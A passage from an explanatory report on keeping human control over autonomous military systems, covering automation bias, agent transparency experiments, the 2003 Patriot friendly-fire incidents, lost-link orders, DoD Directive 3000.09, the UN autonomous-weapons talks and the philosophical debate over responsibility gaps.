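Training may reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy a target-identification task, then offered advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to the bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it. The survey took about 12 minutes, and the cadets had no radio to answer or aircraft to watch, so the result is weak evidence of how a commander in flight would behave.

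Teaching commanders to distrust machines would create the opposite problem, because they would reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Commanders have to be able to tell good advice from bad, and general suspicion doesn't help them do that.

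### A quicker plan and a vaguer picture

*Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications* (Roth and Schulte, 2022) describes an experiment in Munich that resembled the helicopter example. Ten military helicopter pilots each directed three unmanned aircraft in a simulator. During each mission, units on the ground asked to borrow an aircraft, and the pilot had to fit the request into the plan. The pilots did this by hand, chose from several workable solutions from a planning agent, or received the agent's best solution as a single proposal, which they could change.

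The simulation stopped at an unannounced moment, and the pilots marked on an empty map where they thought their three aircraft were. They drew an area around each mark to show where the aircraft might be.

| Average result | By hand | Several solutions | One proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time (presumably in seconds) | 25.2 | 17.9 | 16.7 |
| Workload (0 to 6) | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Error in the aircraft's position | 1.91 | 1.86 | 2.39 |
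| Size of the area drawn | 2.48 | 1.97 | 3.23 |

When pilots were given a single proposal, they were faster and less busy but less aware of where their aircraft were. Roth and Schulte suggest that working out a solution helps pilots remember it and the reasons for it. The experiment had ten pilots and the differences were not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the meta-analysis.

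Choosing from several solutions (the middle column) gave most of the gain in speed without reducing awareness, although it was the most tiring method. Some of the gain may have come from the spacing of the buttons, which were far apart for planning by hand and close together in both assisted versions. Still, offering two or three plans may be worth the extra effort if a commander will soon need to know where the aircraft are.

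Pilots who received a single proposal also drew larger areas, so they seem to have realised that they had lost track. This is reassuring, because a commander who knows this can look again. However, looking again takes time. Even with a finished proposal, the pilots needed about 17 seconds on average to deal with a request, so a 15-second veto window would have closed before many of them had finished.

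### Showing what the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

If the commander takes too long to understand what is happening, the agent can explain some of it. Agent transparency means giving the person information about the agent's actions, reasons and expectations. The usual guide is a model by Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, which divides this information into three levels. The levels might look like this on the second reconnaissance aircraft.

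| Level | What the display shows |
|---|---|
| 1. What the agent is doing | Going around the cloud on the north side |
| 2. Why | The gap under the cloud is too low, and the south side needs six more minutes of fuel |
| 3. What it expects | Pictures of the hidden road by 14:12, with nine minutes of fuel to spare |

The expectation is especially useful for noticing errors. If no pictures have arrived by 14:12, the commander can tell that something is wrong without having followed the agent's reasoning. Software could also detect the missed deadline and raise an alert.

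Researchers at the University of Western Australia have tested transparency in a series of experiments with unmanned vehicles. Participants choose which of two vehicles should carry out a mission, based on travel time, fuel, risk of detection, and conditions such as rain. Software recommends one of the two and is sometimes wrong. The basic display shows how much weight the software gave each factor, and the fuller one also shows its calculations and the predicted effects.

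In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students made faster and more accurate decisions with the fuller display and reported a lower workload. Telling them whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident brought no overall benefit. They rejected more advice, both good and bad, when the software's confidence was lower.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two further experiments, with 73 and 88 students, in which the improvement in accuracy did not clearly recur. When these were combined with four of the group's earlier experiments, the fuller display made decisions more accurate and faster, reduced workload and increased trust. But accuracy improved because people accepted good advice more often. They were no better at rejecting bad advice, and they became more inclined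 to agree with the software.

In the first of the 2025 experiments, the software was right 80 per cent of the time, and the fuller display raised the share of good recommendations that people accepted from 88 to 92 per cent. Out of 100 recommendations, they would accept about three more of the 80 good ones and catch no more of the 20 bad ones. The fuller display therefore helps people complete a mission, but controllability depends on their catching the bad recommendations.

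Letting people choose when to see the fuller display did not help either. They asked for it on 41 per cent of missions, more often when a mission looked hard but no more often when a mistake would cost them more money.

Other results are also mixed. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, although people seemed to examine it more closely without one. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft mention an earlier experiment in which greater transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

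Reviews do not settle whether transparency helps operators. A meta-analysis of 89 experiments, summarised in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, found that transparency reduced errors and improved speed, trust and situation awareness, but possibly increased over-reliance when the machine is wrong. A smaller meta-analysis of ten studies, by Rajabiyazdi, was inconclusive on whether transparency improves performance on average. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, reports some evidence that transparency helps people evaluate plans faster in a joint helicopter and drone mission. Together, these results make a fairly good case for using transparency to save time, but a poor one for relying on it to expose mistakes.

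One likely reason is that an explanation repeats any mistake it is based on. If the agent mistakes smoke for cloud, its explanation of the detour will still be convincing, because the rest of its reasoning follows correctly from that mistake. In the Australian experiments, participants could find the software's errors by comparing its calculations with the map, but few people make that comparison every time. The display should therefore show the camera picture next to the explanation.

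### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports a third incident, in which another American fighter bombed the radar of a Patriot system that had mistakenly tracked it. The batteries had human operators, who were nominally supervising the machine.

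A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined what had gone wrong. Its full report is classified, but a summary is public. MIT Technology Review quotes the finding that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the operators' training taught them to trust the system. According to SpaceNews, the task force concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that the operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets.

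Giving the operators a larger part in the decision would have helped only if they could judge the targets, and several faults made this difficult. The systems for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones performed poorly. The Army also had no good way to merge data from the Patriot radar and other sensors, so the operators could not check a doubtful identification against a combined picture.

According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened. The briefing also called for better ways for air-defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft. A crew that doubted the label on its screen therefore had few ways to check it.

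The protocol was automatic because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time, and waiting for a person to approve each shot could take too long. The system shot down eight or nine Iraqi missiles, and the task force called it a "substantial success". But aircraft are slower than ballistic missiles and much more likely to be friendly, so they need a different balance between speed and checking. A commander of reconnaissance aircraft faces a milder version of this problem if the same veto window applies to avoiding a collision and to abandoning the landing site.

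The engineering psychologist John Hawley, who led the Army's later work on the vigilance of Patriot operators, attributes the shoot-downs to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Blaming the operators alone would leave most of those failures uncorrected. The task force, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, said the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The operators had to supervise a machine with a known weakness, without the information or practice they needed to compensate for it.

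### Orders for a lost link

When the data link fails, no messages get through, so the commander cannot correct any errors. Any remaining control has to come from decisions made beforehand. The order for the second aircraft might specify these decisions as follows.

| To settle | In the valley |
|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Finish photographing the valley road, and start nothing new |
| Area | Stay east of the river and at least 150 metres above the ground |
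| Time | Stop at 14:30, even if part of the road remains |
| Default behaviour | Then circle at an agreed point for five minutes, and return by the northern route |
| Authority that lapses | The agent may no longer descend under cloud or look for other landing sites |

If the commander cancels the road check after the link fails, the aircraft cannot receive the cancellation, but the time limit will still stop it at 14:30.

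Some permissions make sense only while somebody is watching. A commander may let the aircraft fly low because the live picture shows an empty valley, but without the picture the commander can't tell whether the valley is still empty. Such permissions should lapse when the link is lost. Others, such as permission to avoid a collision, must stay in force, because the aircraft would be more dangerous without them.

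None of the usual default responses to a lost link is safe in every situation. An aircraft that holds its position can keep watching the road, but it uses fuel and may be circling where the helicopter needs to fly. One that returns home is easier to recover, but it leaves the landing site unwatched and may cross the helicopter's path on the way back. If it always turns back at once, anyone who can jam the link can end the mission. An aircraft that continues its mission may finish a useful job or spend 20 minutes repeating a mistake.

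The aircraft also has to distinguish a lost link from a short gap. If it turns for home after three seconds without a signal, it will do so whenever a hill blocks the link for that long. If it waits ten minutes, it will keep acting on permissions that should have lapsed. A reasonable compromise is to suspend the riskier permissions within seconds and wait a minute or two before changing the route.

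The commander cannot see the aircraft during this time but can still work out roughly where it is if the aircraft's default behaviour is simple and the commander remembers it. The helicopter crew also need a rule that they treat the landing site as unchecked if no report arrives by a set time, because silence from the aircraft is not evidence that the site is clear.

### When live supervision is rarely possible

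Undersea vehicles normally operate without a radio link because radio hardly carries through water, whereas for aircraft a lost link is an interruption. Sound travels through water at roughly 1,500 metres per second, so at a distance of 15 kilometres a message and its reply take 20 seconds, plus any time spent thinking. Acoustic links also carry little data, so the commander usually gets a few numbers instead of a picture.

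An unarmed vehicle mapping the seabed near a shipping lane might surface every six hours to report by radio. If it begins to drift off course just after a report, the commander cannot notice for nearly six hours. A better display or a quicker commander would not shorten that delay. The commander therefore has to exercise control before the dive, by setting the task, the boundaries and the rules for handling problems, and the agent has to detect its own errors between reports.

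Stopping is also harder to define under water. An aircraft can circle for a while and then land. An undersea vehicle that stops its motor may drift with the current, sink to the bottom, or rise into the path of a ship, depending on its design and location. Under ice, it may be unable to surface. If it keeps going, it may run into a fishing net, leave the permitted area, or use up the battery power it needs to return.

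The better choice therefore depends on the fault and the location. If the vehicle calculates that its position may be wrong by 400 metres and the shipping lane is two kilometres away, it can safely continue for a time and perhaps correct the error using landmarks on the seabed. If the lane is 300 metres away, the vehicle may already be under the ships, and surfacing at once could be the worst choice. It should first move away from the lane, deep enough to clear the ships' hulls, before surfacing. A single instruction such as "surface if in doubt" would put the vehicle at risk when it was least sure of its position.

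If the vehicle surfaces every two hours instead of every six, an error can run for only a third as long before the commander has a chance to see it. However, the vehicle then uses more of its time and energy travelling up and down, and it encounters surface traffic three times as often.

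## Decisions on the use of force that stay with people

A mapping vehicle can reasonably run under water for two hours without supervision, since the likely result of a mistake is lost time or equipment. An armed vehicle needs rules for which decisions about using its weapon the software may make unsupervised. An attack involves at least five decisions, and the usual requirement that a human stay "in the loop" doesn't specify which of them the human must make.

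The three reconnaissance aircraft on the medical flight are unarmed. Suppose a fourth, armed aircraft escorts the helicopter to protect it from anti-aircraft vehicles. The people in charge might be required to approve each decision to use force, be given a chance to veto it, or authorise it in advance.

| Decision | Approval | Veto | Advance authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the objective | The commander accepts "protect the helicopter" when the software proposes it | The software adopts the objective unless the commander objects | Headquarters sets the objective before take-off |
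| Approve a class of target | The commander adds "anti-aircraft vehicles" to the permitted list | The software adds the class unless the commander objects | Headquarters fixes the list before take-off |
| Identify a particular target | The commander examines the picture and confirms what the vehicle is | The software's label stands unless the commander corrects it | The software labels anything that fits a description written earlier |
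| Authorise the attack | The weapon waits for a yes | The attack goes ahead unless a no arrives in time | The software may attack within a set area and period |
| Abort the attack | The software asks before breaking off | The software breaks off unless the commander overrules it | The software breaks off under conditions written earlier, such as people appearing nearby |

Requiring the commander's approval is the most cautious arrangement for the first four decisions, because nothing happens while the commander is busy. But an abort is most dangerous under this arrangement, because the attack continues while the software waits for an answer. Either the commander or the software should be able to stop an attack without the other's approval, and only a person should be able to restart it.

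People use "in the loop" to describe commanders who make quite different decisions. One commander presses "accept" beside a box labelled "anti-aircraft vehicle" and so authorises an attack, perhaps without having identified the target. Another approves the class of target and the area before take-off, but does not choose the specific vehicle that the weapon hits.

### The Pentagon's directive

*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. The revised version of the main American rule, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), doesn't use it either. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over any use of force.

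The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the particular target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It still counts as autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

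The armed escort would be semi-autonomous if the commander picked out each target vehicle, but autonomous if the commander approved only a class of vehicle. This is because the directive treats a particular formation of tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a less clear case, in which a brigade sends drones against a formation it detected 20 minutes earlier and the formation scatters before they arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking what a person selected. The directive sets no fixed time limit on a selection.

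"Appropriate" has no formal definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the setting. A ship's missile defences over open sea do need different supervision from a drone over a town, but the vagueness also means that hardly any design clearly breaks the rule. Other parts of the directive are easier to test. A weapon must finish an attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or request operator input. Its display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will.

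An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from two under secretaries of defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before it enters service. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. The Deputy Secretary can waive the process when there is an urgent military need. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not ban any particular weapon.

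Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against very fast or massed attacks, as long as they select only equipment as targets. Patriot batteries doing much the same work in 2003 killed three aircrew, so limiting a weapon to equipment targets gives little protection to the people inside that equipment. Exempt weapons still have to pass testing and a legal review.

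The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, including the three reconnaissance aircraft. But if one of them labels a truck as an anti-aircraft vehicle and passes the label to the armed escort, the unarmed aircraft's software has in effect identified the target. The directive also does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. Human Rights Watch (2023) raised this gap and called for transparent reviews and limited use of the waiver.

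#### Pressure to revise it

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, so some of the 2023 wording may already have changed. The memorandum blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI. It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Contracts must prevent any company from disabling a system that the forces depend on.

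The Senate Armed Services Committee wants some of the rules in law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's draft of the annual defence bill, which would require:

- a way to intervene in or terminate what the system is doing;
- a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in control;
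- records of target selection and the logic behind it.

The draft would also prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A tester can check for a stop control or a record of target selection much more easily than for "appropriate" judgement. But the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and a weapon could meet all four requirements even if its software identified every target.

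### Britain, Germany, NATO and China

Britain's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". However, it accepts that people can exercise control by setting a system's limits beforehand, so Britain allows at least some attacks to be authorised in advance. The paper gives the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire at hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react.

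The German coalition agreement of 2021 rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely outside human control, which does not settle how much control is enough. NATO's AI principles of the same year call for clear human responsibility and a way to switch off systems that misbehave. They closely resemble the Pentagon's ethical principles, and they do not reserve identifying a target, or any other specific decision, for a person.

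In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. An unacceptable weapon would be lethal, free of human control throughout its task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond what people expected. This definition is so narrow that any weapon with a working stop command would fall outside it.

### What the law asks of an attacker

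The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, sets out three main duties in attack. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts much of it as binding custom.

- **Distinction:** attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
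- **Precautions:** do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

An anti-aircraft vehicle that threatens the armed escort or the helicopter would usually be a military objective. If it is parked beside a clinic, the attacker must also estimate how many people in the clinic might die and judge whether the military advantage justifies the risk. If the helicopter has already turned back, much of that advantage may be gone, although the vehicle looks the same on camera.

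Some lawyers conclude that people must make these judgements. The protocol addresses its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and software cannot be one of them. Proportionality requires weighing lives against military advantage. The two have no common unit, and the advantage depends on plans that no sensor can observe. The duty to cancel an attack also seems to require that somebody can still notice a change in circumstances.

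Other lawyers agree that the duties bind people but say the law does not prescribe when or how people must carry them out. They ask whether the people who launched the weapon could reasonably expect it to hit lawful targets without excessive harm. Similarly, under the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, the rules impose duties on people and do not require a weapon to make legal determinations. If tested software recognises military vehicles better than a tired gunner, the duty to take precautions might even favour using it.

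The disagreement is therefore largely about how many later attacks one human judgement can cover. A test score alone cannot settle this, because the results also depend on which vehicles are in the area. Suppose software labels 99 per cent of vehicles correctly. Among 10 military and 10 civilian vehicles, it will rarely mark a civilian one for attack. Among 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles, it will mark about 10 of each, so half of those marked will be civilian. Even on the view that only the expected result matters, somebody has to judge the specific area and time, and that judgement becomes outdated when a column of refugees arrives.

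### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that also restricts mines and incendiary weapons. Decisions need consensus, so any state can block one. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) does the detailed work.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The wording is provisional until the group agrees on the whole text. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the chair restored the word "identify" and added a paragraph to address concerns that the word would narrow the definition. If a weapon has to do all three to count, a state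 could argue that its weapon is exempt because a person identifies the targets.

The text proposes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a way to make these weapons comply with the law. According to Reaching Critical Will, the chair moved this idea from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move makes it look more like a new duty, which some states do not want. In a United Nations transcript, the chair explains why another much-revised paragraph was removed and acknowledges objections to the word "shall", which usually signals a legal obligation.

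The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but states interpreted it differently. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that references to control and judgement create no legal standards beyond existing law and should not require constant direct control. It also said that the work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

The next step was a conference of the treaty's members in November. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the call for a binding protocol. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that these states wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft in 2027, while a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees proposed finishing in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the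 subject.

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented the conference from agreeing to negotiate a treaty. The experts will instead draft an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate.

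The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Supporters of a treaty replied that existing law was not written with automated targeting in mind. According to bdnews24 (2026), some of them also see a gap in accountability because the law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 states as supporters of a treaty, though Jurist describes them as states that support negotiating one or are open to doing so.

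The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants more definite limits than the experts' text contains. Its working paper for the group's last session recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to objectives that are military "by nature" (ICRC, 2026). A tank qualifies, but a house or a lorry becomes a military objective only through its use, location or purpose, which software is much more likely to misjudge. The restriction would make advance authorisation easier to defend, although an attack on a tank beside a clinic could still harm civilians.

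### Speed, jamming and numbers

Britain's example of the ship is the strongest argument for letting a machine fire without waiting for approval. If a missile will arrive in seconds, waiting may leave the ship with no defence. The argument is much weaker when the target is a parked vehicle that will still be there in ten minutes. Just Security adds that a machine's speed does not protect it against hacking or unexpected surroundings.

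Much of the White House's case concerns a different kind of speed, getting AI into service before rivals do. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego replied by warning against shortening tests or reducing human judgement in the revised directive. In his letter, Gallego (2026) also asked the Pentagon how it would stop adversaries from manipulating weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. An enemy who learns what the software mistakes for a target could exploit those mistakes, and nobody would have time to notice if the weapon fires at once.

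A weapon that needs approval is useless once jamming cuts its link. Just Security describes two responses. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly choose and attack targets without any contact with an operator. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators selected the target groups, and drones that lost the signal could still adjust their path and carry on. Jamming is therefore a stronger reason to let a weapon finish an attack that a person has chosen than to let it choose a new target. Barring a weapon from looking for new targets makes it less effective, since the original target will often have moved. Even an attack that a person chose can go wrong after the link fails, when nobody can abort it.

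One commander can handle only a limited number of vehicles. A commander who reviewed every target from a large group of aircraft might have only a few seconds for each, so commanders will want to approve whole classes of targets. But aircraft that run the same software may all mistake the same bus for a target. A service could also assign more people to the decisions, though that would reduce the savings that unmanned aircraft are supposed to bring.

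### Who authorises weapons on the new combat aircraft

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, told the Associated Press in 2024 that there would always be human oversight when AI-enabled aircraft used weapons. "Oversight" could mean that a pilot approves each attack or only that a pilot can veto one. Similarly, an F-22 pilot gave an FQ-44 "high-level tactical directives" in October 2026, but it is unclear from that phrase whether the pilot had to pick each simulated target.

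Whether the pilot or the aircraft selects targets would also determine which reviews apply. If the pilot selects every target, the aircraft is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review under the 2023 directive. If the aircraft may choose targets from an approved class, it is autonomous and normally needs two senior reviews. Outsiders cannot infer the aircraft's category from its reviews, because the Pentagon does not discuss reviews of particular weapons, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

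Just Security considers it a natural reading of the directive that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, and it knows of no report to the contrary. However, the directive sets out a process for approving such weapons, so its text does not rule out that one has been approved. The Pentagon has not directly said that it uses none.

Even a clear statement about today's aircraft might not stay true. Anduril, which builds the FQ-44, also makes the smaller Altius drone. Just Security reports that the Altius can carry out a whole mission itself and that the company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision to attack. This limit depends on procedure and system design, so a new procedure or a software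 update could remove it without any visible change to the aircraft. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify a semi-autonomous weapon in this way without the required approval, but the public might never learn of the approval.

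## Who answers when something goes wrong

Accountability exists when others can fairly ask an identifiable person or body to answer for an outcome. If a remote pilot steers an aircraft into a hillside, it is fairly clear whom to ask, but if an onboard agent chose the path, the commander may know little more about that choice than the crash investigators do.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

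*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between actions. A manufacturer normally passes control of a machine to its user through the operating manual, which explains what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is therefore responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

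Matthias applies this to a vehicle exploring Mars. If a technician on Earth is steering it, and it falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, nobody is at fault and society bears the loss. In a second case, the vehicle steers itself and learns as it goes, storing pictures of the ground with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross. If it falls into a hole, no command from the technician caused the fall. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gained after landing. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible, and calls this a responsibility gap.

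Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft whose AI deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow's argument has five steps:

1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmer could not foresee the act, because a machine that learns and chooses for itself will make choices its programmer neither predicted nor encouraged.
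3. The commander did not control the act, because the order influenced the machine's choice but did not determine it.
4. Nobody can punish the machine, because punishment has to make the offender suffer.
5. Nobody can therefore justly bear responsibility, and the army should not use the weapon.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can act on their own decisions but cannot be held fully responsible for them. An army could still blame the commander, but it would be punishing the commander for an act he or she did not control.

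He did not apply the argument to the weapons of 2007, which he compared to long-range artillery. An officer who fires a gun accepts that some shells will miss and is responsible for where they land. But he thought a similar problem arises when a person makes the final decision based on information from an AI, such as a fighter pilot who relies on icons marking friend and foe. A helicopter commander who reads "route clear" is in much the same position.

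Matthias's examples depend mostly on machines that learn while they work, and many onboard agents don't. The behaviour tree in Dudek's aircraft doesn't change in flight, and a developer can freeze an image-recognition network after training. Nobody can predict each mistake such a network will make, but testers can measure roughly how often it makes them. Matthias replies that a statistic doesn't help settle who is responsible, because it is no guarantee against errors. This seems wrong, because people often answer for running a risk they knew only as a statistic. An airline that keeps flying with a part that fails once in a thousand flights can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which flight would crash.

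### Answering for the decision to take a risk

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, but argues that commanders have that control when they decide to use the machine. Suppose a commander orders an aircraft to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and then has no contact with it. The commander does not control whether it bombs a particular target, since it might easily have picked another. But without the order there would be no bombing, so the commander controls whether anyone is exposed to the risk of being bombed.

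Himmelreich gives the example of a mountain-rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber, though everyone knows the attempt is dangerous. The climber and a ranger die. The leader may have done nothing wrong, but still has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise. Himmelreich calls such a person answerable, which is different from blameworthy. A commander is blameworthy only if the decision was faulty in some way, such as being reckless or negligent. Commanders cannot plead that errors were unforeseeable, because everyone knows soldiers and machines sometimes misidentify targets.

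Sparrow's own reasoning supports the best reply to the responsibility gap argument. He says that a manufacturer who discloses a weapon's limitations passes responsibility for them to the people who deploy it. If so, those people answer for the known errors, and the gap covers only errors that nobody could reasonably have expected.

The reply works only if the commander had a real choice about using the aircraft. If headquarters ordered its use, headquarters has to explain the risk. Himmelreich also leaves open how improbable an outcome must be before whoever chose to deploy the aircraft is no longer answerable for it. Someone who sends out a camera aircraft plainly accepts the risk of some bad pictures, but it is less clear that they accept the risk of a bizarre fault that sends the aircraft into a school.

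Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". Holding that person responsible is then less unfair, because they agreed to it. However, a general could sign for a system without understanding it, and the signature would not make the system any safer.

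Responsibility can also belong to several people together. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, approaches the problem through collective moral responsibility and the design of institutions. This approach suits a system that hundreds of people helped to build and approve, but it works only if the institution gives each of them a definite duty, because otherwise everyone can blame someone else.

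A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under the First Additional Protocol, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Victims can then receive compensation without waiting for a conviction. But a state that only pays leaves what happened unexplained and has little reason to correct the fault, so it should also investigate and publish what it can.

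The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes up a less common reply, which disputes the claim that nobody can punish a machine. Even if some form of punishment were possible, deleting a program would not explain to an injured crew why an officer trusted it.

### Tracking and tracing

These replies are about finding someone to answer for harm after it happens. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask how designers can ensure beforehand that someone will be able to answer for it, and they set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

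**Tracking** means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. Software that learned to tell wolves from huskies shows how this can fail. It got the right answers only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Tracing fails if the programmers know the system's limits but leave responsibility to commanders who accept it while overestimating the system.

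The two conditions require more under a goal order than under a task order, as the reconnaissance aircraft in the valley shows.

| | Task order: "Check the valley road from the bridge to the pass" | Goal order: "Find out by 14:20 whether the valley road is open" |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | The agent must respond to whether its pictures actually show the road, and report failure if they show only cloud | It must also respond to reasons against a method, such as the danger of revealing the landing site by circling over it |
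| Tracing | Someone must know what the camera and image software can miss, and accept responsibility for relying on them | That person must also know which methods the agent may choose and how each can mislead |

A commander who gives a task order has already weighed many of the relevant reasons in choosing the task, but an agent given a goal order has to take account of reasons the commander may never have stated. Restricting where a vehicle operates can make this easier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, an army could allow goal orders only in areas without villages.

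Tracing requires only one person to understand the software and accept responsibility for it. That person could be a developer a thousand kilometres away, while nobody on the helicopter knows what "clear" means. An army should therefore also require this understanding from whoever decides to rely on the report.

### Blame on the nearest person

A commander may also get too much of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

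In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots had raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. American headlines focused on the pilots, but Airbus knew about the icing problem and had started to replace the sensors, though not on this aircraft. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing, and two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft rather than flying by hand.

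After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

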